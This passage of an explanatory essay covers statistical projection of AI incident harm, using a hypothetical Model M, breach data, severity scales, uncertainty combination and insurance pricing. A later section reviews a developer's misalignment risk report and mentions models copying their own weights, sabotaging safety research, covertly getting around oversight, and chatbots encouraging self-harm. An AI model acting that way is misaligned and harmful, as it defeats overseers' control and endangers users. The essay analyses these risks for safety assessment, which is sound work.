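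Another objection is that even a heavy-tailed distribution underestimates the chance of extreme harm. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) argues that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", outliers that arise through a separate mechanism. On this account, a release of radiation above some threshold can turn into a runaway disaster, so smaller accidents would be a poor guide to the largest ones. The evidence comes from a handful of extreme events and is suggestive at best. If the same is true of AI, a projection from Model M's wrong drug doses would be no guide to a catastrophe with a different cause.

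#### A maximum that didn't hold

*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) analyzed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each between January 2007 and April 2015. Breaches this large made up under 10 percent of all breaches but over 99 percent of stolen records. Their frequency barely changed, but the tail index fell from 0.57 to 0.37, which means that a larger share of them were extremely large. A projection based only on the count would have missed this increase in severity.

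An earlier study had found a tail index of about 0.7 and concluded that the mean breach size was infinite. Wheatley and colleagues found an even heavier tail, but they also found a maximum breach size, about 200 million records in 2015, which made the mean finite. They expected this maximum to grow by half over five years. Their data omitted the almost 40 percent of breaches with no reported size.

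Yahoo disclosed in 2017 that a 2013 breach had affected all 3 billion of its accounts, more than ten times the study's estimated maximum. In the study's model for 2015, changing only the maximum, to 3 billion, raises the average large breach from about 6 million records to 32 million. The study used 619 large breaches, a hundred times as much data as Model M's developer had, but its estimated maximum still proved too low within two years.

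The study also found that the frequency and size of breaches each grow roughly as the 0.6 power of the organization's size. A company ten times as large would have about four times as many breaches, each four times as big, and lose 16 times as many records. If agents show a similar pattern, Model M's severity distribution will shift as larger customers adopt it.

### Measuring the severity of AI incidents

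Reports of AI incidents rarely give the harm in dollars. MIT's AI Incident Tracker instead uses a language model to rate the harm in each entry of the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale with 13 categories of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm, and five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The model's ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

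The scale can rank incidents, but an analyst can't add up the levels without deciding how much worse each one is than the last. Suppose four of Model M's incidents are at the second level, one is at the third and one is at the fourth. If each level is three times as bad as the one below, the total is 4 + 3 + 9 = 16 times the harm of a second-level incident. If each level is ten times as bad, the total is 4 + 10 + 100 = 114, and the fourth-level incident accounts for 100 of that. An incident can also appear in several categories, so adding across categories can count the same incident more than once.

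#### Entries that cover thousands of cases

A single entry in an incident database can describe one victim or a whole population. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm and found two entries for 2024, each about one suicide, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual cases, three reported safety tests, and three described broad patterns of harm. One of the last three covered a warning from psychologists about chatbots on Character AI.

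The team's software estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Harm rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025 when measured in entries, but at least 5,000-fold when measured in cases. The average 2025 entry covered between about 800 and 9,000 cases, although half of the entries concerned individuals.

An analyst should separate entries about thousands of users from those about single incidents before fitting a severity distribution. Such an entry is closer to an estimate of exposure or prevalence than to a single large incident, and treating it as a single incident would produce a heavy tail that is an artifact of how journalists write.

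#### Harms too small to report

MIT notes that its scale leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. These harms may exceed all the harm in the incident record. If one in ten of Model M's 4,800 million remaining conversations wasted a cent's worth of somebody's time, the cost would be $4.8 million, 20 times the $240,000 expected from incidents at a tail index of 1.2.

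Nobody would file a report about a lost cent, so a projection from incidents can't include harm this small. A developer could measure it by sampling conversations or by comparing users with similar people who don't use the model. Sampling error would be small because the harm is common and no single case adds much to the total. It is much harder to tell whether the model caused the harm and whether its benefits to the same people outweigh it.

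### Combining the uncertainties

Each part of the projection for Model M has its own error. The analyst can express each error as a factor f, chosen so that the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying between the estimate divided by f and the estimate multiplied by f. Mengesha and colleagues do the same, using log-normal distributions, and acknowledge that they have no formal method for choosing the factors.

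| Source of error | Factor | Share of the combined variance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed incidents | 3 | 13% |
| Trend in the incident rate | 5 | 27% |
| Future exposure | 2 | 5% |
| Mean severity | 10 | 55% |

These factors are judgments, but the earlier calculations support their rough size. Correcting for late reports raised Model M's projection from 40 incidents to as many as 114. Uncertainty in the growth parameter gave a range of 6 to 201 around an estimate of 31. The factor of 10 for severity may be too small, because changing the tail index from 1.2 to 0.8 with a $1 billion cap multiplied the mean by 13.

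Multiplying the four factors gives 300, which is too pessimistic if the errors are independent, because they are unlikely all to go the same way. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors add like the sides of a right triangle:

√((ln 3)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)²) = 3.1

and e^3.1 is about 22. With a central estimate of $240,000, the 95 percent range for the expected harm is $11,000 to $5.3 million.

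The calculation also shows that better information about severity would help more than a better forecast of exposure. A perfect forecast of exposure would reduce the overall factor only from 22 to 20, while cutting the severity factor from 10 to 3 would reduce the overall factor to 10. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on following up known incidents to find out how much harm they caused, rather than on refining its exposure forecast.

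The central estimate is a median. The average is about 3.5 times as high, at $830,000, because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail. An analyst who multiplies four middle estimates will therefore underestimate the expected harm. The range also covers only the uncertainty in the mean. The actual total can be far from that mean, because the 40 incidents may or may not include a very large one.

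#### When errors move together

The four errors probably aren't independent. If customers give Model M riskier agent tasks, both the incident rate and the harm from each incident will rise, so an analyst who underestimates one will probably underestimate the other. Other errors can partly cancel. Missed incidents are often minor, so an analyst who misses them underestimates the number of incidents but can overestimate their mean severity.

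| Assumption | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| All errors independent | 22 |
| Trend and severity have a correlation of 0.5 | 38 |
| Missed incidents and severity have a correlation of −0.5 | 14 |
| All four perfectly correlated | 300 |

No AI developer has a long enough series of projections and outcomes to measure these correlations. An analyst can avoid some of them by projecting each stratum separately, because one assumption about the future share of agent tasks then changes exposure, rate and severity together.

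### Making a decision with a wide range

The top of the independent-error range is almost 500 times the bottom, well past the point at which Mengesha and colleagues would abstain. A developer can't abstain, because leaving Model M running is also a decision.

A wide range can still settle the question if all of it lies on one side of a threshold. If withdrawing Model M would cost its users $50 million, even harm of $5.3 million, the top of the range, wouldn't justify withdrawal. Narrowing the range wouldn't be worth the effort unless new evidence suggested a much heavier tail.

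When the threshold falls inside the range, the developer should compare the cost of acting with the average harm it would prevent. Suppose a filter would prevent all the remaining harm but block legitimate requests worth $500,000 to users. The filter is worth installing because the average remaining harm is $830,000, even though the central estimate is only $240,000. An investigation that costs $20,000 needs to prevent only a small part of that harm to pay for itself, so the threshold for investigating should be far lower than the threshold for withdrawal.

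Some organizations may prefer to limit the chance of a bad outcome. They could investigate the model if the chance of more than $1 million in harm exceeds 10 percent, and withdraw it if the chance of more than $10 million exceeds 5 percent. For Model M these chances are 18 percent and 0.9 percent, so the developer would investigate but leave the model running.

The trend classes that Mengesha and colleagues use also come with recommended actions. An Escalating harm calls for an urgent response, such as regulation or an investigation into its causes, whereas a Mitigating one needs continued monitoring. These classes depend on the direction of the trend, not on the amount of harm. They can help a regulator decide what to look at first, but a harm that grows from two minor incidents to five is Escalating even though it may not justify withdrawing a model.

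#### Updating as incidents arrive

A developer can set triggers in advance for reopening the decision. At its estimated rate, Model M would cause an average of four incidents every four weeks. If the developer investigates whenever there are nine or more in a four-week period, the chance of a false alarm is about 2 percent per period and about 19 percent over the remaining 40 weeks. The trigger would detect a tripling of the rate within four weeks 84 percent of the time, but a doubling only 41 percent of the time.

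After an alarm, the analyst updates the estimated incident rate. With the Jeffreys prior, nine incidents in weeks 13 to 16 raise the projection for the last 36 weeks by less than half, from 39 incidents to 56, even though that many incidents in a month would worry a developer.

One expensive incident can change the projection much more. If Model M's seventh incident costs $1 million, the estimated tail index falls from 0.86 to 0.50, and the mean severity, with losses capped at $1 billion, rises from $45,000 to $1.9 million. The developer therefore also needs a trigger based on severity, such as any single loss above $100,000, and should expect the projection to change abruptly when such a loss occurs.

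Triggers are useful only if the developer respects them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document discussed below, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so when a decision is pending.

### How a developer argues that future harm is low

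There is no severity data to fit for catastrophes that haven't happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a different approach in its section on misalignment, which covers harm from models that act against their developer's intentions. The section covers only catastrophic outcomes, so it would exclude the false police tip and most other incidents in a projection like Model M's.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular contexts. For each one, the risk is

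probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

Anthropic then argues that enough of these factors are small. For example, it calls unknown, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely" because its tests and its experience with earlier models would probably have revealed it. It is less confident about problems that appear only in particular contexts. Together, these claims imply a "very low" risk, but Anthropic rates it "low" to allow for uncertainty. In February it had rated the risk "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

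This resembles the safety analysis in which nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor could fail and assign each a probability and a cost. Wheatley and colleagues point out that such an analysis is reliable only if the list is complete, and that studies of actual accidents have almost always found more risk than the analyses predicted. Defenders of the method reply that engineers often restrict an analysis to certain kinds of accident, so its total isn't meant to include the risk from every kind.

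Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying its own weights to outside computers or sabotaging safety research. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but not enough to rule out other pathways. If a developer has already worked on eight dangers, those dangers are no longer a representative sample of the ways its models could fail.

#### The claim that supports the others

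Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. If the claim is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is little sabotage, but a dangerous model with strong covert capabilities would produce the same clean record.

A mistaken belief about covert capabilities would affect several factors at once. Suppose each of the three factors in the formula is uncertain by a factor of 10 either way. Their product is uncertain by a factor of 54 if the errors are independent, but by a factor of 1,000 if that one mistaken belief causes all three errors.

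Anthropic's recent record gives some reason to doubt that incident counts are complete. Mowshowitz notes that the company overlooked the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests until trouble at OpenAI prompted a review, even though the models weren't trying to hide them. Anthropic found the fourth break-in only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behavior.

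Safeguards can also be absent without the analyst knowing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An analyst who used the filters' test results to estimate the formula's share of harm not prevented would have set it too low for those chats, because the filters prevented nothing there.

#### What METR accepted

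In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

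METR's agreement relies on the models' limited capabilities, and that reason no longer applies once there is a more capable model. The agreement is therefore evidence about the models Anthropic had in July 2026, and much weaker evidence about their successors. An argument based on safeguards can also apply to the next model if the safeguards still work.

The review was light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models had crossed the threshold Anthropic had set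 as an early warning. METR thought they plausibly had.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A forecast of 40 incidents can turn out to be wrong, but it is hard to say what, short of a catastrophe, would show that a "low" risk had really been moderate. Cotra thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can judge it. Cotra also doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, because AI systems might begin to improve themselves rapidly.

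### How insurers set a price

Insurers have to set prices even when they have seen few claims. Wheatley and colleagues describe frequency and severity models as insurers' standard approach, including for risks that are changing and hard to estimate. Trout and colleagues use the same approach in their formula for AI agents.

An insurer has an advantage over someone projecting total harm, because it can choose the cap. A policy limit is the most it will pay for one incident. If Model M's smallest loss is $1,000, the average payment is:

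| Policy limit | Tail index 1.2 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4,700 | $15,900 |
| $10 million | $5,200 | $27,500 |
| None | $6,000 | Infinite |

Suppose a company gives Model M 2 million agent tasks a year. At 128 incidents per billion tasks, it should expect about one incident every four years. With a policy limit of $1 million, the insurer's expected payment is between $1,200 and $4,100 a year, depending on the tail. The insurer can charge the higher figure plus an amount for expenses and uncertainty, without knowing which tail is right. The premium is therefore a poor measure of total harm, because losses above the limit fall on the customer or the victims.

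When a customer has few claims of its own, actuaries combine its record with that of similar customers, a method called credibility weighting:

rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × rate for similar risks

Z rises from 0 toward 1 as the customer's record grows. The gamma prior described earlier gives the same result. With the predecessor's billion conversations as the prior, Z for Model M after 720 million conversations is 720/1,720, or 42 percent, and the combined rate is 9.3 incidents per billion. For a new kind of AI product there may be no similar customers, so the second rate is a judgment too. Insurers can limit the damage from a bad judgment by selling one-year policies and changing the price when claims arrive.

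Short policies and limits don't protect an insurer from many claims at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it should expect about ten, with a standard deviation of about three. Suppose instead that each company has a 0.5 percent chance of a claim of its own, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that a defect in a shared model produces a claim from all 1,000. The expected number is still about ten, but the standard deviation is about 70, and the insurer needs enough capital to pay 1,000 claims in the same year. It could limit the total it will pay for defects in any one model, or charge more to customers who depend on the same model.
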